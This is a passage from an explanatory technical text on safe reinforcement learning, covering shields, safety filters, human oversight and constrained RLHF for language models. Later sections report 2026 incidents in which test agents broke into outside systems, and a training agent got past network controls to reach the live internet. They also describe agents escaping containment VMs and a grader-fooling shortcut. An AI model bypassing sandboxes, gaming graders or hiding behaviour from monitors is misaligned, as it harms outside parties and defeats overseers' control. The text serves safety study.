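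## Blocking actions and asking for help

The gate rule needs a stronger guarantee than a limit on average cost. The designer knows exactly what the rule forbids, so a separate program can check each action the robot proposes and stop it from entering the lane early. This works with almost any learning algorithm because the program checks only the proposed actions. A sandbox does a similar job for a language model. The designer has to decide what to build into the program before training, and what feedback the learner gets when the program blocks an action.

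### Four ways to overrule a learner

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds a shield from a temporal-logic rule and a coarse model of what the environment might do. In one example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot water tank. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out per second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Within those rules, the agent has to learn which water levels save the most energy.

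The method treats the problem as a game against the environment. It finds every situation from which a controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to another such situation. For example, opening the valve at 94 litres doesn't break the rule immediately, but the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and in that time 6 litres could flow in and none out, which would fill the tank. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres.

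The gate rule needs the same kind of planning. If the robot needs 2 metres to stop, the shield has to make it start braking at least 2 metres before the lane unless the signal shows clear. Blocking only the last step into the lane would be too late.

The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. If 3 litres per second could flow into the tank, opening the valve at 93 litres might make it overflow. In this design, once the environment does something the model excludes, the shield allows every action from then on. A designer would probably prefer the robot to stop and ask a person for help.

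For continuous actions such as acceleration, a program can replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, do this with a linear model, fitted before training, of how each action changes a safety measurement. Chen and Liu (2023), in *Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments*, use the known physics of a vehicle instead. For each obstacle they calculate

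$$\phi=d_{\min}^2-d^2-k\,\dot d,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $\dot d$ its rate of change, $d_{\min}$ the required distance and $k$ a constant. With $d_{\min}=1$ and $k=2$, an obstacle 2 metres away has φ = −3 if the distance is constant and φ = 1 if it is shrinking by 2 metres per second. When φ is zero or more, the program looks for the acceleration $u$ closest to the proposed one, $u^r$, that makes φ fall fast enough:

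$$\min_u\;\lVert u-u^r\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot\phi\le-\eta\,\phi.$$

Suppose the vehicle's proposed action is to accelerate forward by 1 and sideways by 0.5, but the constraint requires it to brake by at least 0.5. The program changes the forward acceleration to −0.5 and keeps the sideways acceleration at 0.5.

*Recovery RL* (2021), by Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, uses recorded data that include violations to estimate how likely an action is to lead to a violation later, so it doesn't need a formula for danger. If the estimate is above a threshold, a separate recovery policy, trained only to reduce that risk, takes over.

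In 2021, Wagener, Boots and Cheng introduced SAILR, the method that fell back on a braking rule in the comparison with SOOPER. SAILR measures how much risk an action adds. Suppose braking now has a 1% chance of ending in a collision, and taking the proposed action before braking has a 4% chance. The action adds 3 percentage points of risk, so if the threshold is 2, the robot brakes instead. For the learner, the episode then ends with a penalty.

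| Method | Needed before training | Feedback to the learner when overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | A rule and a cautious model of the environment | Only safe actions to choose from, or a penalty for the proposed action, or the reward of the replacement |
| Nearest safe action, as in Chen and Liu's basic version | The vehicle's physics and the obstacles' positions and speeds | The reward of the corrected action, credited to the proposed one |
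| Recovery RL | Recorded data with violations in them | The outcome of the recovery action, credited to the proposed one |
| SAILR | A backup policy and an estimate of its risk | A penalty and the end of the episode |

### When blocking speeds up learning

Suppose a robot can move in eight directions and the shield blocks five of them. If the robot picks at random from the other three, it tries each one about every three steps instead of every eight. The advantage multiplies over a sequence of moves. If the robot has to get five moves right in a row and the shield leaves three choices each time, its chance of success per attempt rises from 1 in 32,768 to 1 in 243.

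A shield that replaces actions after the robot has chosen them may not have this effect. If the robot still picks from all eight actions and the shield turns every blocked one into "wait", one of the three safe actions, the robot waits on six steps out of eight. It tries each of the other two safe actions once every eight steps, no more often than it did without a shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the agent rank several actions. The shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action, and the agent can update its estimates for the rejected ones too. If the agent ranks three actions, it can learn about up to four in one step.

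Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded agents usually learned faster. In a small grid world with walls and bombs, an agent with a shield reached the highest reward, while one with only a large penalty for unsafe actions did not. In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out but had no effect on the score, probably because it ruled out too few of the submarine's choices.

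Chen and Liu measured larger effects in a simulation where a vehicle had to cross an area with 50 moving obstacles and earned a reward only at the far side. They combined their filter with several learning methods and ran each version with ten seeds. The collision and success rates come from runs of 50 episodes.

| Version | Episodes to reach the target reward | Collisions | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
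| No filter | Not reached in 1,000 | 31.7% | 2% |
| No filter, novelty bonus | Not reached in 1,000 | 47.8% | 5.2% |
| Filter | 254 | 0.8% | 50.2% |
| Filter, penalty for corrected actions | 331 | 1.0% | 43.8% |
| Filter, novelty bonus | 23 | 1.4% | 71.4% |
| Filter, learning from corrections | 26 | 0.8% | 89.8% |

The novelty bonus rewards the vehicle for reaching unfamiliar states. Without the filter, it mostly led to more crashes. With the filter, it cut the number of episodes from 254 to 23 but slightly raised the collision rate. An exploration method that is reckless on its own can therefore be very efficient when something else prevents most of the damage. Adding random noise to the policy network barely reduced the number of episodes, to 251, so the filter doesn't make every exploration method effective.

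These numbers come from a single simulated task in which the filter had exact information about the vehicle and the obstacles' positions and speeds. Even so, it couldn't prevent every collision. In one case, four obstacles closed in from three directions and no safe action was left.

### When blocking slows or distorts learning

A cautious filter can block useful actions. Chen and Liu's vehicle often got stuck near its starting point because the filter kept pushing it back from obstacles it could have driven around. A modified filter that predicted where the obstacles were going raised the success rate from 50.2% to 68.6%, but it hardly sped up learning. The vehicle still needed 245 episodes to reach the target.

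Too much caution can make the vehicle less safe. Chen and Liu also tested a related filter that restricted the vehicle's actions for every nearby obstacle, including harmless ones. Its collision rate was 1.8%, compared with 0.8% for the basic filter. Their explanation is that the extra restrictions sometimes left no way to avoid the dangerous obstacles. This fits the 2026 experiments with directional constraints, in which loosening the safety layer sometimes made the agent safer.

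Blocking also deprives the learner of data. If a shield blocks all turns above 1 metre per second, the robot never learns whether it could turn safely at 1.3. SOOPER's fallback rule becomes less strict as data from similar situations accumulate, but a shield built from a fixed model stays equally strict. A neural network may also overestimate the value of turns the robot has never tried, in which case the robot keeps proposing them and the shield keeps rejecting them.

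*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) infers a model while the agent learns and builds the shield from that instead of from a fixed model, which helps when nobody can write down a model in advance. But a model inferred only from experience can't include a danger that nothing in that experience points to, so the robot still needs other protection at first.

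Another problem is that the learner can credit the wrong action. Suppose the robot proposes to enter the lane early and the shield makes it wait. The signal then clears, and the robot delivers its goods and earns 1 point. If the learner credits that point to the proposed action instead of the wait, it learns to favor entering early. This does no harm while the shield is on, but if someone removes the shield, the robot drives into the lane before the signal clears.

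Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to penalize an agent for proposing a blocked action. In Chen and Liu's test, the penalty increased the number of episodes from 254 to 331. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the only agent to find the best path had a shield, a ranking of three actions and no penalty. In another, an agent with the same kind of ranking reached the highest reward despite penalties.

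Chen and Liu had much more success when they recorded the action the vehicle actually took. They stored the filter's corrections separately, as examples of good driving, and trained on a fixed mixture of these and the vehicle's own actions. The vehicle then needed 26 episodes instead of 254. They say this is because the learner no longer credited results to the wrong actions and could copy safe actions instead of discovering them.

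Alshiekh and colleagues say that a shield that replaces unsafe actions has to stay on after training, whether or not the agent is penalized for choosing them. The final policy may still choose unsafe actions despite a penalty, and the agent has no reason to avoid them without one. SAILR aims to train a policy that is safe without intervention. It ends the agent's episode with a penalty whenever the backup policy takes over, so the agent has a reason to avoid such situations. Its guarantee for deployment without the backup still allows some risk, which depends on the intervention threshold and on how well the agent has learned.

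In *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) train a student policy to imitate a guide that protects it. They first train the guide in a controlled environment where violations do no harm. The guide has no information about the later task, so it learns only to explore varied states while keeping violations low. During the real task, it protects the student, which earns a bonus for choosing actions the guide would be likely to choose. The bonus is weighted by the student's Lagrange multiplier, so the guide's influence fades as the student becomes safer. They report that this prevented almost all violations in the real task, and that the student learned faster than with a guide that hadn't learned to explore.

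There is little reason to remove the warehouse's gate shield. Checking a signal and a stopping distance takes almost no computation, and the rule still matters after training.

### Human intervention in Atari games

Sometimes nobody can write down the rule, although a person would recognise the danger on sight. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested how far human judgment could replace a rule in three Atari games. They chose outcomes to treat as catastrophes, all of which a player could still avoid at the last moment:

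- In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers.
- In Road Runner, the agent must not die on the first level.

A person watched every frame for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The experimenters then trained a neural network, called the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set it to err toward blocking too often rather than too rarely. The Blocker then replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

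Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With human intervention and then the Blocker, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 500 to 10 per 100,000 frames. The catastrophes there were more varied, and the agent found situations that the Blocker misjudged. As the agent improves, it also reaches situations that the human never saw, so the Blocker's training data become less representative.

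Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties without blocking. The catastrophe rate never fell to zero, although they had expected that a large enough penalty might soon stop the catastrophes. In Pong, the agent forgot how bad catastrophes were after avoiding them for a while, and had to cause more to relearn it. Blocking doesn't have this problem. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one previously rewarded for causing catastrophes.

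Human labour was the main obstacle to using the method more widely. Saunders and colleagues estimated that other Atari games would take years of human time. By a rough calculation, watching all 100 million steps of a long training run at ten frames per second would take about 2,800 hours, or 350 eight-hour days. A Blocker can take over earlier, but only after it has been trained on enough dangerous frames, which take longer to collect when danger is rarer. If one frame in 10,000 is dangerous and training requires 1,000 such examples, someone still has to watch for about 280 hours.

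### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

An agent that decides when to ask for help could save much of this time. The example of the two identical-looking warehouses showed why a cautious agent may need help, but not how often it has to ask. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues studied this with an agent that can ask a mentor at any step to show the action they would take. The agent gets no other feedback, not even a reward, and aims to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor does.

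Their main assumption is that advice carries over to similar situations. If μ(s, a) is the chance that action $a$ causes no catastrophe in situation $s$, and π(s) is the mentor's action there, they assume that

$$\bigl|\mu(s,\pi(s))-\mu(s,\pi(s'))\bigr|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

With L = 0.01 per metre, following advice the mentor gave for a position half a metre away changes the chance of a catastrophe by at most 0.5 percentage points.

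This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks for help on a share of steps that falls to zero can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the situations into many sections, and the safe action may differ from one section to the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong. With L = 1, a wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000 per step, but over a million steps the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls below 1 in 50,000.

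To rule this out, they also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn from examples. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. A standard learning method predicts the mentor's action, giving more weight to the policies that have predicted well so far.
2. The agent compares its situation with earlier ones where it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
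3. If none of them is close enough, it asks the mentor and follows the advice. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action.
4. It also asks at random from time to time, to keep improving its predictions.

The agent looks only at cases with the same action because advice to brake near a corner is not evidence that accelerating there is safe. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the damage from each one. Halving the distance at which a situation counts as familiar halves the maximum damage per mistake, but the agent may need to ask four times as many questions to cover a floor.

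A year later, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to an agent that must also earn reward, in an environment with no resets where some mistakes are permanent. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided keeps losing reward for the rest of the run. The extension builds on the guarantee against catastrophes. Each step is worth at most 1 point, so if the agent has a small total chance $r$ of ending up somewhere worse than the mentor would, it loses at most about $rT$ points in $T$ steps.

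Both the lost reward and the number of questions grow at most as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Both averages per step therefore go to zero, but very slowly if $n$ is large.

| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Increase in steps needed to halve the share of questions |
|---|---|---|
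| 1 | 32,000 | 16 times |
| 2 | 100,000 | 64 times |
| 4 | 250,000 | 1,024 times |
| 10 | 530,000 | 4 million times |

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and obtaining one is still an open problem. It also takes a lot of computation. They suggest that recorded data could cover some kinds of situations, so the agent would need to ask many fewer questions.

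The agent also isn't guaranteed to do better than its mentor, who may not be optimal. Plaut and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm by Kosoy (2019) that can. It approaches the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but it assumes that the numbers of states and possible environments are finite.

### Questions as a third cost

With a mentor available, the designer has to weigh three costs: samples, violations and questions. The two algorithms by Plaut and colleagues make this trade differently. With one dimension and a million steps, the 2024 bounds allow 100,000 questions and an added risk of catastrophe of about 1%. The 2025 bounds allow only 32,000 questions, but an added risk of about 3%. (Both pairs leave out constants and logarithms, so only the direction of the trade means much.)

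Questions can also replace samples, because an agent can learn from one demonstration by a mentor what might otherwise take many attempts. Chen and Liu's filter played a similar role when the vehicle learned from its corrections. Those corrections took up nobody's time, but a person needs time to answer questions. If the warehouse robot makes 4,000 decisions (20 in each of its 200 episodes) and its situations have two dimensions, such as position along an aisle and speed, the 2025 formula gives about 1,000 questions. At ten seconds per answer, a supervisor would spend nearly three hours on them. This might be acceptable once, but with four dimensions the number of questions rises to about 1,700.

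The designer can save most of that time by having the robot ask only about what no rule or model covers. The shield handles the gate, and the robot can learn about light shelf collisions by trying, since the owner has already accepted some of these. The robot would still need to ask about things like an unfamiliar door or a spill on the floor. Before asking, it should stop somewhere it can safely wait, because the supervisor may take longer than ten seconds to answer.

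## Applying this to language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward usually comes at the end, from a program that checks the answer or from people who judge it. The model has far more actions to choose from than the warehouse robot, which has only a handful of movements. It picks each token from tens of thousands, and does so hundreds or thousands of times in one answer.

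In a common form of this training, the model writes several answers to the same task. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the better answers more likely and those in the worse answers less likely. Exploration is undirected because it comes only from random sampling. Suppose a method that solves a hard problem appears in one of every 1,000 answers. With eight answers per task, the chance of seeing it is about 0.8%. If all eight answers fail, they earn the same reward, so comparing them provides no training signal.

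### Entropy and how training uses it up

Researchers measure the remaining randomness by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities $p_i$:

$$\mathcal H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats entropy as a direct proxy for the variety of reasoning paths a model can sample.

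Training tends to lower entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. If every token were a choice between two options, and entropy were calculated with natural logarithms, the model would take the less likely option about once in 21 choices at 0.188 and about once in 76 at 0.070. Over 100 such choices, the chance of taking the more likely option every time would rise from under 1% to about 27%. As entropy falls, more of the answers in a group are therefore identical.

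This was a single run, but the mechanism is general. Rewarding successful answers concentrates probability on them, so the model samples fewer alternatives, and the next successful answers are even more alike. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the drop in entropy mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, those in answers that did better than expected. It also identifies three settings that affect how entropy changes: the diversity of the training data, the reuse of answers from older versions of the model, and the clipping threshold, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. The threshold probably matters because the limit is relative to the token's current probability. With a 20% threshold, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only about 1.2% in one update, while a token at 90% can rise to nearly 100%.

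Low entropy also hurts the final result. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which the loss of diversity leaves training with less to learn from and worsens performance. *Revisiting Entropy* found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also more poorly calibrated, so their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right. This is a problem for any scheme in which an agent asks for help when it is unsure.

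Some methods counter entropy collapse by adding an entropy bonus to the objective. *Revisiting Entropy* reweights positive-advantage tokens during training so that they contribute less to the loss of entropy, and reports better performance. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that methods favouring rare or varied answers improve accuracy and slow the collapse. *What Broke & Why* warns, however, that a model with very high entropy explores but becomes incoherent.

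Entropy also can't distinguish an unusual proof from an unauthorised command. A method that rewards rare answers without accounting for constraint violations has the same weakness as the novelty bonus that made Chen and Liu's unfiltered vehicle crash more often.

### What a KL penalty holds back

Developers often add a second control, a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The objective becomes

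$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(y)\bigr]-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $y$ is a complete answer, $r(y)$ its reward and β the weight of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and grows as the new model favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

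Suppose a model can answer a programming task in three ways. Its usual method earns 0.5 points. A better solution earns 1 point, and so does a forbidden shortcut that fools the grader. The table shows where training would end up if the algorithm found the best policy exactly.

| Policy | Usual method | Better solution | Forbidden shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 98.9% | 0.1% | 1% |
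| β = 1 | 98.2% | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| β = 0.1 | 37.7% | 5.7% | 56.6% |
| β = 0.05 | 0.4% | 9.1% | 90.5% |
| β = 0.1, and the shortcut costs 1 point | 86.9% | 13.0% | 0.006% |
| β = 0.05, and the shortcut costs 1 point | 4.3% | 95.7% | Almost 0% |

With a strong penalty, the model rarely uses either the shortcut or the better solution. Weakening the penalty makes both more common, but the shortcut stays ten times as common as the better solution at any positive β, because the two earn the same reward and the reference model gave the shortcut ten times the probability. If the developer drops the penalty entirely, the objective favours neither, and the model will probably settle on the one it samples first, which is usually the shortcut. A separate cost for using the shortcut changes the ratio and makes a weak penalty much safer, but it requires a way to detect the shortcut.

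The table leaves out one way a KL penalty can help exploration. When training is about to eliminate all but one option, the pull towards the reference model keeps the others available. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses this by identifying low-entropy tokens that are vulnerable to collapse and applying the penalty most strongly to those that drive it. It also orders the training tasks, starting with those where the model's answers differ least in meaning. The penalty's strength can therefore vary by token, but it still pulls the model towards whatever the reference model did, good or bad.

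### A separate cost for harmful answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced a version called Safe RLHF, in which one learned model scores how helpful an answer is and another scores how harmful it is. The language model maximises the first score subject to a limit on the second. This is the same constrained problem as the robot's, with harmful answers, such as toxic or deceptive ones, in place of collisions.

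Later methods kept the constraint but changed how the algorithm learns about it. ZPGPD-HF (Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops both learned scoring models and works directly from human judgments, because a language model can exploit the errors in a learned score. It adjusts multipliers and guarantees only that the constraint is met on average over training.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask for more. Every policy that runs during training has to obey every limit, including the slightly altered copies of the model that exist only to gather feedback. They give two reasons. Somebody may evaluate or even deploy a model from the middle of training, and evaluators have to read what the altered copies write. Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, builds on the log barrier that Ni and Kamgarpour used:

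1. The current model answers a batch of prompts, and evaluators say whether each answer is acceptable. The algorithm converts their votes into a margin, the distance between the model and the limit, and subtracts an allowance for error.
2. The algorithm nudges the model's parameters in many random directions. Each altered copy answers one of the same prompts, and evaluators say which of the two answers is more helpful and which is less harmful.
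3. From these comparisons, the algorithm estimates which changes would improve helpfulness and which would widen the margin. The barrier gives the margin more weight as it shrinks.
4. The algorithm takes a step so short that no margin can lose more than half its size.

The conversion in the first step uses a formula for how people vote. Under the most common formula, an answer that 73% of evaluators accept is about 1 unit inside the limit, and one that 52.5% accept is about 0.1 units inside. The barrier divides by this margin, so the estimates have to be very precise near the limit. Overestimating the margin by 0.05 weakens the barrier's push by about 5% when the margin is 1, but by a third when it is 0.1.

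In the second step, both versions use the same random seed, so less of the difference between their answers is due to chance.

The safety proof requires a starting model that already meets every limit with room to spare, and Chen and colleagues suggest using an ordinary fine-tuned model. The proof also assumes that the voting formula is right, that the model's behaviour changes smoothly with its parameters, and that whenever the model is close to one or more limits, some change to its parameters would move it away from all of them at once. Under these assumptions, with high probability, no policy breaks a limit at any point. The limits apply to averages over many answers, so a model that meets them may still write some harmful answers.

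Chen and colleagues first compared ZO-LBPG with ZPGPD-HF on a synthetic problem with six states and three constraints, using ten seeds. They then compared the two on a language model with 3 billion parameters, using three seeds.

| Test | Method | Policies over a limit | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, reliable feedback | ZPGPD-HF | 66.6% | −0.118 |
| Synthetic, reliable feedback | ZO-LBPG | None | 0.052 |
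| Synthetic, noisy feedback | ZPGPD-HF | 68.9% | −0.179 |
| Synthetic, noisy feedback | ZO-LBPG | None | 0.048 |
| Language model | ZPGPD-HF | 43.5% | −0.51 |
| Language model | ZO-LBPG | None | 0.025 |

A third version of the language model, trained only for helpfulness, ended with a margin of about −0.9. ZO-LBPG, which obeyed the constraint throughout, raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74. ZPGPD-HF raised it to 2.94 over the same number of updates, so the improvement with ZO-LBPG was roughly a third smaller.

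This result is encouraging, but the experiment was very different from ordinary training. The experimenters froze the language model and trained an add-on with only eight parameters. The scoring models from Safe RLHF simulated 256 evaluators in place of people, and the 300 updates used roughly 157 million simulated judgments. The same models also measured the results, so the test can't reveal harm that they fail to detect.

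The theory asks for even more. To get within about ε of the best policy with $d$ trainable parameters, it needs on the order of

$$\varepsilon^{-8}+d^5\varepsilon^{-7}$$

human judgments, without logarithms. Chen and colleagues point out that the leading term doesn't depend on $d$. But it exceeds the other term only when ε is below $1/d^5$, which for eight parameters is about 0.00003. For any practical accuracy, the number of parameters dominates, and a full language model has billions.

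The experiments also can't have relied on the theorem as written. For the synthetic problem with reliable feedback and a 1% chance of failure over the run, the formula gives an error allowance of at least 96 units. The largest starting margin was 0.52, so the algorithm would have classified its safe starting policy as far over the limit. The runs presumably used a much smaller allowance. Their lack of violations is evidence that the method works in practice, but it doesn't follow from the proof.

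### Violations that reach other people's systems

During training, a harmful written answer goes no further than an evaluator, but an agent that runs code or searches the web can reach a stranger's computer. Even if the agent has only a 1 in 100,000 chance per episode of trying something forbidden, it will make about ten attempts in a million episodes. If one of them earns a reward, the algorithm makes that behavior more likely.

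In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was the year's best-known incident, and although it happened during testing rather than training, it changed how OpenAI trains its models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The reasons were the incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the stricter standards caused significant costs and delays to research, and the monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation it covered.

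The next incident did happen in training, on 20 September. An agent was practising identifying a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but when its searches failed, it found a gap in the network controls and got answers from a public chatbot on the live internet. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided not to resume training that model, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour".

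That remark matters to anyone who hopes to solve the problem with a cost term alone, because a penalty or multiplier takes effect only after the agent has contacted an outside system. The emergency stop also came late. The run should have halted automatically but didn't, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, but cash.ch's *Nach Hacks* gives the pause as eleven days, which fits 20 September. Frontier models now train without live internet access and practise on stored web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI also had agents attack the new environment, and that they found ways out of the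 virtual machines meant to contain them. OpenAI says it has fixed these escape routes. Singh reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the stage before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to predict text. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek outlet InfoCom that relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. The delay is therefore not evidence of a violation during Anthropic's training.

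### Arguing for safety before the run

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes safety cases as a standard to work towards, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

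Under the guidelines, developers should fix training tasks so that the model earns no reward for exploiting them, use versions of the model from the current run to attack their own sandboxes, and keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter. Penalising only what a detector catches can teach a model to hide the behaviour, and The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines would prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one could veto the run, according to the Chinese site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

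A safety case can still rest on a false assumption. OpenAI's safety case for the run it stopped in September assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. Because OpenAI had written that assumption down beforehand, it was at least clear which control had failed, and the company had a reason to stop other runs that might depend on the same control.

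By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's process and acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases. According to InfoCom, OpenAI also says that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it doesn't know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want shared standards so that the more careful developers don't fall behind. The sample counts for small problems leave out this competitive pressure, because a robot that learns slowly loses reward but usually isn't at risk of being replaced by a less careful one.

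### Which tools carry over

Of these strategies, training in a simulator carries over best to language models. An agent can practice on a stored copy of the web, as the robot does in a simulated warehouse, and make mistakes without affecting anyone outside. As with the robot, the skills may transfer imperfectly to the live web, because live pages change and respond to what the agent does.

Shields also work for language models when a program can check the rule, such as "no connection to the live internet". But a shield's guarantee depends on a correct model of the environment, and a capable agent is much better than a robot at finding where that model is wrong. When its searches failed, the agent in the September incident tested its network access, whereas a warehouse robot with a blocked route waits or tries another aisle. A developer therefore has to keep retesting the sandbox as the agent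 improves. Otherwise the shield can fall behind, as the human-trained Blocker in Road Runner did when its agent reached new situations.

The reference model can serve as the known safe policy, as Chen and colleagues assume. This is reasonable for short answers to familiar kinds of prompts, where a developer can collect thousands of judgments before training. It is less certain for an agent that does long tasks with tools, because the reference model may never have been in the situations that the new policy reaches.

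Language models have no good counterpart to a known cost function. The warehouse robot can register every touch with a sensor, but the harm from a text depends on who reads it and what they do next, so the cost has to come from human judgments or from a model trained on them. Such a cost covers only the kinds of harm that someone thought to include, and training pushes the language model towards whatever the score misses. Multipliers, barriers and the other methods for handling cost work on language models, but they enforce a limit on the score rather than on the harm.

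The safety margin has a similar problem, because any estimate of it is only as reliable as the scorer. A model that refuses every request should have almost no cost, which would make the margin about as large as the limit. For harms so serious that the limit has to be zero, the margin is also zero, as it was for the gate rule.

Methods that certify new actions from similar ones that were safe work worst for language models. SafeOpt could approve a slightly sharper turn because a slightly gentler one had been safe. But changing one character in a command can make it delete a different folder, so one command's safety is weak evidence that similar-looking commands are safe. Counting states doesn't help either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token texts.

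## Measuring learning speed and violations in the same run

Anyone choosing among these methods has to rely mostly on published experiments. These often support the claim that a method is sample-efficient with a learning curve for the reward, and the claim that it is safe with the constraint cost of its final policy. Neither result includes the constraint cost during training.

### Five ways to score a run

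| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Return after a fixed number of steps | Average return per episode of the policy at that point | All costs |
| Final cost | Average cost per episode of the last policy | Everything that happened during training |
| Cost rate | Total cost during training divided by total steps | Whether the cost came from a few terrible episodes or many mild ones |
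| Worst episode | Highest cost of any training episode | How often such episodes happen |
| Longest run of unsafe steps | Longest unbroken series of unsafe steps, as a share of the episode | How much harm each step does |

Suppose two robots each train for 100 episodes of 50 steps, and each takes 200 unsafe steps in total. Robot A takes two separate unsafe steps in every episode. Robot B spends four early episodes entirely in a forbidden area and never goes back. Both have a cost rate of 0.04. B has a lower final cost than A, 0 compared with 2, but its worst episode has a cost of 50, compared with 2 for A.

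Small choices in how violations are measured can also make a method look safer than it is. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* measures the size of violations as the average excess across only the episodes with a violation. A robot that exceeds its limit once, by 50, scores 50. If it also exceeds the limit by 1 in 99 other episodes, its score improves to about 1.5. The paper also reports the share of episodes with a violation, which would reveal the additional violations. *CSPO* (2026) counts how often the average cost is above the limit, but only after the first 30% of training, which leaves out the period when an untrained agent is likely to do the most damage.

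Experimenters also often measure cost in separate test episodes instead of the training episodes. The highest cost that Wendl and colleagues reported for SOOPER, for example, is an average over a batch of 128 episodes, not the cost of the worst episode. If 127 episodes have a cost of 20 and one has a cost of 600, the average is about 24.5, which is within a limit of 25.

### Long violations and short ones

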